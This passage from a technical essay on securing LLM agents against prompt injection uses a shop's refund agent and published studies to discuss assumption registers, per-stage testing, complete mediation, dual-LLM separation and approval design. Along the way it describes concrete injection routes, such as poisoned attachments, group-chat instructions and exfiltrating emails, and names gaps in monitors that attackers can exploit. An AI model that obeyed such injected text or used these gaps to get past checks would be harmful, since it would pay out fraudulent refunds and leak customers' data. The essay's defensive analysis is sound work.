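The field about missing controls is needed because checks may return nothing more often than teams expect. When Yang ran judges on another team's collection of risky shell commands, a platform filter stopped every response from Claude Haiku in four batches, leaving 40 commands without a verdict from that judge. A researcher can drop such cases from the analysis, but a deployed agent must still either run the command or refuse it. If its software treats a missing verdict as approval, a response blocked by the provider's safety filter lets the command through without the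 shop's check.

### Five entries for the shop

The following entries describe the shop as it was before anyone added a filter for attachments. The results are invented.

| What the stage reads | What it assumes, and who supplies it | If that control is absent | Last test | Test again after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: customer's message, as text | the intake filter has removed demands for false refunds (the shop) | only the planner's own resistance remains | filter passed 10 of 200 attacks; planner alone obeyed 60 of 200 | a new filter, planner model or prompt |
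| Planner: worker's summary, as text | the worker reports what the records show, whatever an attachment claims (the model's provider) | the planner takes the attacker's claim as fact | 12 of 40 poisoned attachments put a false claim in the summary | a new worker model, prompt or file type |
| Planner: saved note, as text | notes contain only facts the shop has confirmed (nobody) | already absent | none | a first test, then any change to the memory |
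| Refund step: order number and amount, as parsed values | the planner requests only refunds that customers are owed (the shop, for messages only) | it pays any amount | paid 50 of 50 false requests | any new way for text to reach the planner |
| Reply check: finished reply, as text | the web page shows nothing until the check finishes (the shop's web team) | a customer may read an address before the check blocks it | blocked 98 of 100 replies containing another customer's address, with streaming off | turning on streaming, or letting another agent write replies |

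The entry for saved notes shows that the planner's designer trusted them because they came from the shop's own memory, though nobody checks them. A coverage matrix would also show the missing check, but not why the designer thought that was acceptable.

The worker kept the false claim out of 28 summaries either because of how its provider trained it or by luck, so the entry for summaries lists a protection that the pipeline's designers did not build.

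The planner's first entry gives a rough idea of how much the intake filter helps. If the filter's and planner's errors are independent, about 5% × 30% = 1.5% of false demands in messages succeed with the filter running, and 30% succeed without it. But the attacks that get past the filter may also be the ones the planner is most likely to obey. The team can check this without sending more attacks by counting how many of the 10 that passed the filter are among the 60 the planner obeyed.

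Paying 50 of 50 false requests looks like a terrible result, but any dependent stage would do the same.

### Three control points in LivePI

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) published a partial example of such a record and a case that shows why one is useful. They attacked OpenClaw, an agent with access to email, chat, files and a cryptocurrency wallet, on a real server with test accounts. They ran 169 attacks, delivered through seven routes, on five models.

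Instructions posted in a group chat succeeded in all 15 cases on every model, even when the sender had never been paired with the agent. Attacks in emails succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. Zhao and colleagues read OpenClaw's code and found that it passed messages from any group member to the model labelled "user", just like the owner's messages. Content from tools, including email, was labelled "toolResult".

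The register would record that the model relied on "user" meaning the owner, and that the software applying the label didn't ensure this. OpenClaw reserved some tools for the owner, but a stranger's message could still influence what the model decided to do. The researchers call the labelling one principal cause, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that because no test changed the label alone. The chat attacks were direct requests, whereas the emails used more elaborate disguises, ten in all.

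They then built a defence with three control points:

| Control point | When it runs | Role | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| before_prompt_build | before the model reads its input | prompt rewrite | last boundary before the model reasons |
| before_tool_call | after the model proposes a tool call | tool gate | last boundary before side effects |
| after_tool_call | after the tool returns | output review | containment and evidence after the action |

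Even this much helps a designer, because it shows that reviewing output can't recall a payment and that only the tool gate runs between the model's decision and the action. To serve as a register, it would also need test results for each control, the effect of losing each one, and the changes that would require new tests.

For the first control point, Zhao and colleagues describe a pattern matcher that flags suspicious text and passes a verdict to a policy, which decides what to do. The role given for this control point, "prompt rewrite", suggests that the text is removed before the model reads it, but a later stage designed on that assumption would be safe only under some settings of the policy.

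The three controls also depend on one another. The tool gate uses verdicts from earlier detectors and a record of whether the session has touched sensitive data, which the control after each tool call helps to maintain. The gate allows a call if none of its rules raises a concern, so it might treat a missing detector verdict like a clean one, although its other rules on commands, costs and types of tool would still apply. For long tool outputs, the review covers only samples from the beginning, middle and end. This belongs in the field on form because an attacker could put something between the samples.

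With the defence running on GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%, though this counts actions sent for human review as stopped. Of 899 tool calls in ordinary tasks, the defence sent eight to a person and blocked one. Those are good results, but the researchers had added seven rules for the resources that the attacks targeted, such as wallets and firewalls, and they don't claim general protection.

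### Sending attacks directly to each stage

A team can begin testing with the stage furthest downstream, bypassing everything before it. The tester sends the refund step false requests in the format the planner uses, then tests the planner by planting notes in the memory and forging summaries from the worker. Each payload needs a harmless counterpart, such as a true note in the same layout, because a stage that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

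A test has to give the stage the same kind of input it receives in production. Yang's test actions came with descriptions written by people, and 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer. On one set of 87 dangerous actions, a DeepSeek judge missed seven without the descriptions and none with them, counting referrals to a person as misses. The main results therefore come from judges that couldn't read the descriptions.

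Smaller differences can matter too. The three Claude judges each assessed about 100 actions in batches of ten and again one at a time, and 10% to 16% of their verdicts differed between the two methods. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. Yang also found that the software around the judges had added the titles of nine saved project notes to their input. Removing the titles changed a few verdicts but none of the main findings. The shop's team should save the exact input a check receives, since it may differ from what the team thinks it sent.

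A clean result also needs enough attempts behind it. If none of $n$ independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

for large $n$. After 20 failed attacks the rate could still be 14%, and getting the limit down to 1% takes about 300. Applied to LivePI, 0 of 169 gives a limit of 1.8%, but for the four attacks through code repositories the limit is 53%. Even these figures are generous, because attacks built from the same templates aren't independent and an adaptive attacker will try something else.

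### Switching off one check at a time

The team runs the next test in a copy of the system that can't move real money. They send the same attacks first with every check running, then with each check switched off in turn. Hossain and colleagues did this with ChannelGuard's gates.

If switching off a check changes nothing, the check may be useless, or another check may be catching the same problems. Running each check alone helps to tell which. With six checks, switching each off once and running each alone takes only 12 of the 64 possible on-off combinations, but will miss some overlaps among three or more checks.

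Zhao and colleagues tested their two preventive layers only together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The repository attacks run hidden code when the agent imports a package, which the researchers note bypasses checks on the prompt, so the tool gate presumably stopped them by blocking the install or run command. Repeating the same attacks twice, with a different layer turned off each time, would have shown each layer's contribution.

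Switching a check off simulates only one kind of failure. The team should also test what happens when the check times out, returns an error or returns an empty answer, since different code may handle each case.

### Tracing the attack and crediting the block

The team also needs a harmless marker in each payload. The worker's summary can omit random codes like those in Wang's canary experiments, so the team could instead use an unusual but plausible fact, such as a refund of £417.23 approved by a manager who doesn't exist. The worker is more likely to include that, and anyone reading the logs can recognise it in the planner's reasoning.

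The log should record the result of every check, including those that would have come after the first block. This requires a test in which each check records its result and lets the text through. The log should also put referrals to a person in their own category and record what the person decided.

Some checks also keep state between calls. The tool gate that Zhao and colleagues built blocks all further calls once it has blocked too many in one session. If a tester sent 50 attacks in one session, the gate might detect the first few and then block the rest automatically, yet the log would show nearly all 50 as stopped. Testers can avoid this by starting a new session for each attack, and can test the automatic blocking separately.

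### When to test again

The tests are worth repeating whenever the team changes the model or provider, edits a prompt, or adds a tool or source of text. They are also worth repeating after a change to a vendor's defaults or the order of agents, since either can determine whether a check runs. The team can have its software rerun the relevant tests whenever one of these changes appears in the configuration.

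That won't catch a change on the provider's side. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of them. Twelve of the 50 followed a refusal, and two showed a change of version in the transcript. In the other 36, the only sign was the field in each response that records which model served it.

The substitution was also uneven. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one of the three sets but only 32% in another. Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. A team that tests with only one kind of content could be measuring a different model from the one that judges other content. Monthly tests wouldn't reliably detect the substitution either, because both versions were serving requests during the same collection.

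The substitution did little harm to this study, since neither version's misses correlated much with those of the rules. But a version change can matter much more. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, against 4 for Sonnet 5. A team that upgraded would have received far fewer complaints from honest users and might have taken that for an improvement.

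The model version doesn't fully explain the number of false alarms. An earlier run, also recorded as using Sonnet 4.6, raised only 6, but the actions were delivered to it in a different way. A register entry should therefore record the prompt, batch size and file format as well as the model.

Yang recommends logging the served model on every call. The shop could compare that name with the one in its register and, whenever the two names differ, send refunds to a person until someone has rerun the tests. The name in a configuration file isn't enough, because it may be an alias. All 1,638 of Yang's requests for "deepseek-chat" went to a model called deepseek-v4-flash. Requesting an exact version may help. In the only run that did so, for three Claude models, every response came from the version requested, but the Opus version in that run was the one that had earlier replaced Opus 5.

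### Objections to keeping a register

People stop updating documents, and a register of assumptions that describes last year's system could be worse than none. The best protection is to make the tests part of the software release process, so that changing a prompt automatically voids its entries. This doesn't cover assumptions about people and content, which can become false without any change to a configuration file, for example when outsiders gain the right to edit a help page that the agent reads. Those entries need an owner and an expiry date, and some will still become outdated.

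The register's list of untested routes would also be useful to an attacker. Attackers can find many gaps without it, as Aim's researchers did with Copilot, but it would save them time and show them which attacks the team has never tried. The team should restrict access to the register as it would for reports of unfixed vulnerabilities. However, this may prevent people who need an entry from reading it, such as the colleague who adds a parcel-tracking tool. One compromise is to share the assumptions widely and restrict the payloads and success rates.

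False confidence is harder to deal with. A full table can make a system look safe, and a team that has to produce one for an auditor may care more about filling the cells than about what goes in them. After an RAF Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case was badly flawed and had become a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

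The team can make this less likely by recording "10 of 200, our own attacks, March" instead of "covered", and by having someone other than the stage's designer run the test. It can also accept "nobody" and "untested" as answers, so that people have no reason to hide them. None of this helps if managers look only at how many entries are complete.

### Whether registers reduce failures

The case for registers in agent systems is based on reasoning and individual examples. None of the agent experiments described so far compared teams that keep a register with teams that don't, so they can't show whether a register reduces successful attacks. Yang's log revealed a change that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and tracing labels through OpenClaw's code revealed a likely cause of the group-chat failures. These examples are evidence that recording what a stage receives can reveal a mismatch,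 but they don't measure how often a busy team would find or fix one.

A trial wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give several teams the same agent with a dozen planted gaps, then count the gaps each team finds. Half the teams would fill in a register of each stage's assumptions, and the rest would spend the same time on ordinary security testing. Measuring again six months later, after the teams had changed models and added tools, would be more useful than the first count.

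## Designs in which later stages do not rely on earlier detection

The shop's refund step pays whatever the planner requests, so it is only as safe as the filters in front of the planner. It could check each refund itself. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for computer protection. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The paper also advises scepticism about saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

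The "is_safe" flag in OpenAI's example of a refund agent is a stored result of this kind. It is also the wrong basis for deciding on a refund, because it records only that a message looked harmless, not whether the shop owes the customer money.

### A refund step that checks for itself

Under complete mediation, the refund step takes only an order number and an amount from the planner. It gets everything else from sources the planner can't write to:

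1. It reads the customer's identity from the login session and confirms that the order belongs to that customer.
2. It looks up what the customer paid, subtracts earlier refunds, and refuses any amount above the remainder.
3. It applies the shop's own rules, such as a limit of 30 days after delivery.
4. It sends the money only to the card that paid for the order.

The identity has to come from the login because an injection could make the planner name someone else. The payment company's acceptance of a request proves little about whether the refund is authorised, since the shop's credential works for any refund. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

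The step also has to check the balance and record the payment as a single operation. Otherwise, two requests for £40 that arrive together could both pass the check when only £40 remains.

With these rules, the step never pays more than the order cost and never pays a stranger, whatever the planner has read. It would have refused the repeated refund in Liu and colleagues' attack. It would also refuse a repeat if the first payment really had bounced, so staff would have to handle that case.

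The refund step still can't verify whether a kettle arrived cracked. A customer who lies about it can get a refund without any injection, and the shop has to handle that like any other fraud, such as by asking for the kettle back. The check also depends on the order records being correct. If the planner can edit them, an injection can make it change the record and then request the refund.

### Denying by default and limiting privileges

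Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles deal with that weakness. Under fail-safe defaults, a system allows only the actions that someone has explicitly permitted. They argue that this makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. If a designer mistakenly leaves a tool off a list of permitted tools, honest work stops and people complain, whereas if the tool is mistakenly left off a list of forbidden tools, the system allows it and probably nobody notices.

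Under least privilege, each program has only the permissions its job requires. The shop's planner needs no permission to edit orders. The worker needs to read only the logged-in customer's orders, and the database can enforce that limit. If saved notes and shared files also contain no addresses, attacks that ask for another customer's address fail whatever route they take, because nothing in the session can obtain one.

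These limits don't help when the attacker wants something the task requires. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tested a version of least privilege in which a model removes unneeded tools at the start of each task. Successful attacks on GPT-4o fell from 152 to 20.

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) puts a validator in a separate process between the model and its tools. Fokou tested it by assuming that an attacker already controlled the model and sending harmful tool calls straight to the validator. In its default configuration, the validator blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks with no false alarms. In its strictest configuration, it blocked all of them. Fokou wrote both the system and the test cases, so these figures need independent confirmation. The validator decides most cases by fixed rules but passes harder ones to a classifier and then to a language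 model, so part of its protection still relies on detection.

### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text away from any model that can call tools. With the shop's delivery note, it would work like this:

1. The planner asks to open the attachment.
2. Ordinary software stores the text under a name such as NOTE_1 and shows the planner only the name.
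3. The planner sends NOTE_1 and a question about it to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The software stores the answer as ANSWER_1. The planner can use that name in a tool call, and the software fills in the value when it makes the call.

A hidden line in the note can't directly instruct the planner, because the planner never reads it. The quarantined model does read it and may obey. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a quarantined model that drafts an email. The attacker can't choose the recipient but can change the draft, perhaps to include private data or a new injection aimed at the user's colleagues. In the shop, an answer saved to memory could likewise carry an injection to the next planner that reads it.

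Sometimes the planner needs an answer before it can choose the next step. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, can restrict that answer to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. They argue that a yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

That is reasonable when the planner asks whether an email mentions a meeting. But if it asks whether head office has approved a refund, an attacker can get the refund by making the answer "yes". The pattern therefore relies on someone ensuring that no payment depends on an answer drawn from untrusted text.

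The planner's question can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a formal model of this pattern in which the attacker's answer may depend on everything the planner passes to the quarantined model, including secrets. If the planner includes the customer's home address in its question, the address may appear in a draft to an outsider.

### Fixing the plan before reading

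In a plan-then-execute design, the planner writes all its tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted content, and ordinary software then runs them in order. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version that also checks the plan against fixed security rules before anything runs.

For the cracked kettle, the plan might be to find the order, open the delivery note, ask the quarantined model whether the items match, refund the price in the order record, and write to the customer. Text in the note can't add a step to this plan, but it can change any value that a step takes from the note. If the plan were to refund the amount shown on the note instead, the attacker would choose the amount.

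Dongol gives a machine-checked proof of a related guarantee. When the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. An attacker then learns nothing through an injection that the plan wouldn't have revealed anyway. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection makes a single tool call.

Locking a tool protects private data only if the lock comes early enough. One of Dongol's example agents reads an email, then a secret, and only then locks its sending tool, so an injection in the email can make the agent send the secret before the lock. Locking the tool between the email and the secret still exposes private data that was already in the agent's memory. To prevent both leaks, the agent must lock the tool before it reads the email.

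The theorem covers leaks but not attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, such as a false refund. The plan also loses access to the withdrawn tools, so an agent that had to read the delivery note before paying could no longer pay. As Dongol points out, a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy the definition of security, so a team has to measure completed tasks separately.

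A fixed plan also relies on the user being trustworthy, and the shop's users could be anyone. If a customer demands a refund they aren't owed, the plan will include it, and only the refund step's own rules can stop the payment.

Untrusted text can reach the planner again if the system makes a new plan on a later turn. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes injections that are activated by a trigger, such as the user saying thanks. The injected text stays in the conversation without affecting the current plan, then takes effect when the system next decides what to do. The shop could prevent this by leaving untrusted text out of later turns, but the planner would then have less information when the customer asks a follow-up question.

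A fixed plan rules out more work in some jobs than in others. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, it should cause little loss for an email assistant, which shouldn't take new instructions from emails anyway. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. In about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on what the agent read. A fixed plan could complete such tasks only if it listed the possible branches in advance.

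### Enforcing rules on where data came from

CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems published in 2025, use ordinary software to keep the provenance record, so a worker that has read an attack can't alter the record.

In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how software then checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from, without any change to the model. An ordinary sandbox only restricts what a program can reach, so if it permits email at all, an injected instruction can make the agent send private data in a plausible message. According to the same paper, features inherited from Python make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

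FIDES attaches labels to data. One label records whether the data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and another lists who may read it. If a model produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ combines theirs:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U.$$

When two inputs are combined, only people allowed to read both may read the result. A summary that draws on the shop's order record and an untrusted delivery note is itself untrusted, even if it sounds official. This solves the problem of the worker's clean sentence about head office, because rewording a claim doesn't change its label.

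Software then applies two rules before each tool call. The decision to take a consequential action and the values used in it must both be trusted, and a message may go only to people allowed to read its contents. The shop could apply both rules to refunds and confirmations, which would block a refund if its amount was copied from an attachment.

The customer's message is harder to label. FIDES normally treats the user as trusted, which is wrong for the shop. But if the shop marked every customer's message as untrusted, the software would block every refund a customer asked for. Costa and colleagues mention a richer label that lists everyone who could have written the data. The shop could then accept a request influenced only by its staff and the logged-in customer, and apply the refund step's limits to it. If a delivery note by an unknown writer also influenced the request, the label would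 list another possible writer, and the software would send the request to a person.

All of this depends on correct labels and policies. If the software labels a source as trusted but outsiders can edit it, every rule will let their instructions through. The rules also don't prevent some kinds of harm. For example, instructions in an email can make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it.

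### What these restrictions cost

Costa and colleagues tested several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack counts below leave out cases that the researchers found the benchmark had misjudged. The completion rates are simple averages of the four environments, with no attack under way:

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label rules | 0 | 41.9% |
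| Hidden text, with no way to read it | 0 | 46.5% |
| FIDES without its rules | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with its rules | 0 | 50.0% |

Without its rules, FIDES let attacks through because the planner could open the hidden text. Adding the rules stopped the attacks but lowered performance by about 11 percentage points. A larger drop, about 24 points, came before the rules applied, much of it because GPT-4o confused the names of stored values and made unnecessary calls.

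Better models should recover some of the lost tasks. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41% with GPT-4o. But better models won't recover tasks that the rules exist to forbid, such as reading a file and carrying out the payment instructions in it.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The labels were therefore certain to cover every attack in the test, whereas a shop would have to label its fields without a list of the attacks it will face.

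Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparisons like the one in the table are unfair to the restricted designs because developers rarely let ordinary agents take consequential actions unsupervised. GitHub's Copilot Chat, for example, runs read-only tools by itself in a popular code editor but asks the user before using others. The researchers therefore counted the tasks each design could finish without asking anyone, if the ordinary agent had to ask before every consequential action and the restricted designs only when a call broke a rule.

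With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval, and adding label rules raised this to 35.5%. FIDES finished 50.1%, and Prudentia, a new version whose planner is given the rules and is designed to avoid breaking them, finished 59.1%. Across the tasks they completed, the ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals and FIDES about 19.

Those approval counts cover only successful tasks, so a design that fails more often can appear to need fewer approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

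Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent in every setting and never needed approval. However, the user's tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, which are the most favourable case for separation because an agent can do them without reading any untrusted text.

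Both studies used simulated services, so neither shows how many of a real company's tasks would survive the rules.

### Limiting what one agent combines

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply because it needs no labels. It lists three things an agent may be able to do: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change something or communicate externally. An agent should have at most two of these abilities within one session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

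The shop's agent has all three, since it reads attachments, uses order records and pays refunds. The shop could require approval for refunds. It could also use separate sessions, so that one agent reads the attachment without seeing any records and another handles the order.

This kind of split works only if what the first agent can send the second is tightly limited. If the first agent sends a written summary, the second is also processing untrustworthy input and has all three properties again. The first agent could instead send a few checked fields, such as an item code that must match one in the order. An attacker could still cause the wrong item code to be sent, but couldn't use it to pass instructions to the second agent.

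Meta lets an agent change which properties it has during a session if the change is one-way. For example, an agent could browse the web and then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This resembles Dongol's fence and depends on timing in the same way.

Meta claims that the rule reduces the severity of attacks, but gives no measurements of its effect or its drawbacks. The rule does not cover less serious results of injection, such as false statements in a reply. A team has to judge which inputs are trustworthy and which data is sensitive, and a wrong judgement removes the protection without any visible failure.

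### Whether detectors can be the main control

The people who built these systems mostly reject detection as a primary control. Costa and colleagues say that statistical defences can't give strong assurance, and Kolluri and colleagues say that security-critical systems can't rely on them entirely. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences. Fokou objects to safety instructions in a prompt because the model processes them the same way as the attack.

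The case for not relying on earlier detection is stronger when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a filter misses 1% of attempts and an attacker sends 300 independent variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid gives the same result however many times the attacker tries.

The first argument for detectors is that designs that do not rely on them have low completion rates. An agent that finishes half its tasks may not be worth buying, and many of the blocked tasks are ones people want agents for, such as reading a bill and paying it. Detection also lowers risk against ordinary attacks, as ChannelGuard's gates did on Qwen, but it does not lower risk against reworded attacks.

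Detectors can also catch harms that rules about tools and data don't prevent. CaMeL and FIDES both treat direct injection as out of scope, and neither can detect a misleading summary. Meta recommends using its classifiers alongside the Rule of Two.

The answer to this dispute depends largely on whether a company would let the unrestricted agent act alone. If it would, the fair comparison is between completing 84% of tasks without separation and 50% with it, which is a large loss. If the company would require approval for every consequential action anyway, separation saves work. Both answers can be right within one company, because its agents' actions vary widely in importance.

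A detector is a poor substitute for a rule when the rule can state exactly what is allowed, as with refunds. It is still useful in front of the rule, where it can reduce the number of attacks that get through to it and alert staff to someone who keeps trying. Detection may be the only automatic check available when no rule can express the right answer, as with the tone or honesty of a reply, and the team then has to limit the harm from anything the detector misses.

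### Matching the control to the stakes

For the shop, the choices might look like this, with invented limits:

| Action | What decides whether it happens | Use of detectors | Person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | a credential limited to the logged-in customer | none | none |
| Send a reply | the recipient must be the logged-in customer | check the content | spot checks |
| Refund up to £50 | the refund step's rules, with caps per customer and per day | hold suspicious requests | spot checks |
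| Refund over £50 | the same rules, then approval | move suspicious requests up the queue | approves before payment |
| Refund to a different card | the agent has no tool for it | none | staff do it themselves |

If the shop caps automatic refunds at £1,000 a day, it can't lose more than that through them each day, even if every filter fails. On a busy day, the cap will also make some honest customers wait.

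An action that the shop can undo needs less protection beforehand. Fokou's system saves a copy of whatever a destructive action is about to change, so someone can restore it later. That would work for a deleted note in the shop's memory but not for an email containing a customer's address, which can't be unsent. The size of a payment is therefore a poor guide to how much harm other kinds of action could do.

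### When a person's approval is a real layer

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. An approval button provides only this opportunity. Whether the person adds a layer of defence depends on what they see and have time to do.

If the approval screen asks the reviewer to confirm the worker's summary, "Refund approved in advance by head office", the reviewer is relying on the same false sentence as the planner and will probably miss the same attacks. A screen that shows the order record, earlier refunds and the customer's photograph gives the reviewer some evidence that doesn't depend on the attacker's text. The shop should also label the photograph as supplied by the customer, since customers can fake photographs.

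The approval has to cover the exact action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply to an email, but the system records only that the agent may send one message. The agent follows an injected instruction and uses that permission to send private data, so the system then blocks the reply the user approved. Approving the exact contents prevents this, though a small amount of information still leaks to an attacker who can time the messages.

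Kolluri and colleagues propose a way to request human approval less often. If an email contains ten tasks, a person can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but the person then vouches for everything in the text, including any line in white type that they can't see. An endorsement screen would therefore have to show exactly what the model will read. The researchers leave the design of such screens to future work and warn that attackers may try to manipulate what people see there.

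The number of approval requests also matters, because people who see them constantly start approving them without reading. Researchers call this confirmation fatigue, and Meta gives a user blindly confirming a warning as an example of how its rule can fail. If the shop sent all of its 300 daily refunds for approval, at 45 seconds each, somebody would spend 3¾ hours a day on them, nearly always clicking yes. If it sent only refunds over £50, and there were 20 of those a day, careful reviews of three minutes each would take one hour. Attackers will respond by asking for £49, so the smaller refunds need caps.

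The shop can measure reviewers' miss rate as it would a filter's, by adding false requests to the queue and blocking any resulting payments. If reviewers approve 20 of 50 false requests, the miss rate is 40%, and the shop should find out whether the screen, the workload or the evidence is the cause. It should also make unanswered requests expire so that no refund is approved without a reviewer's response.
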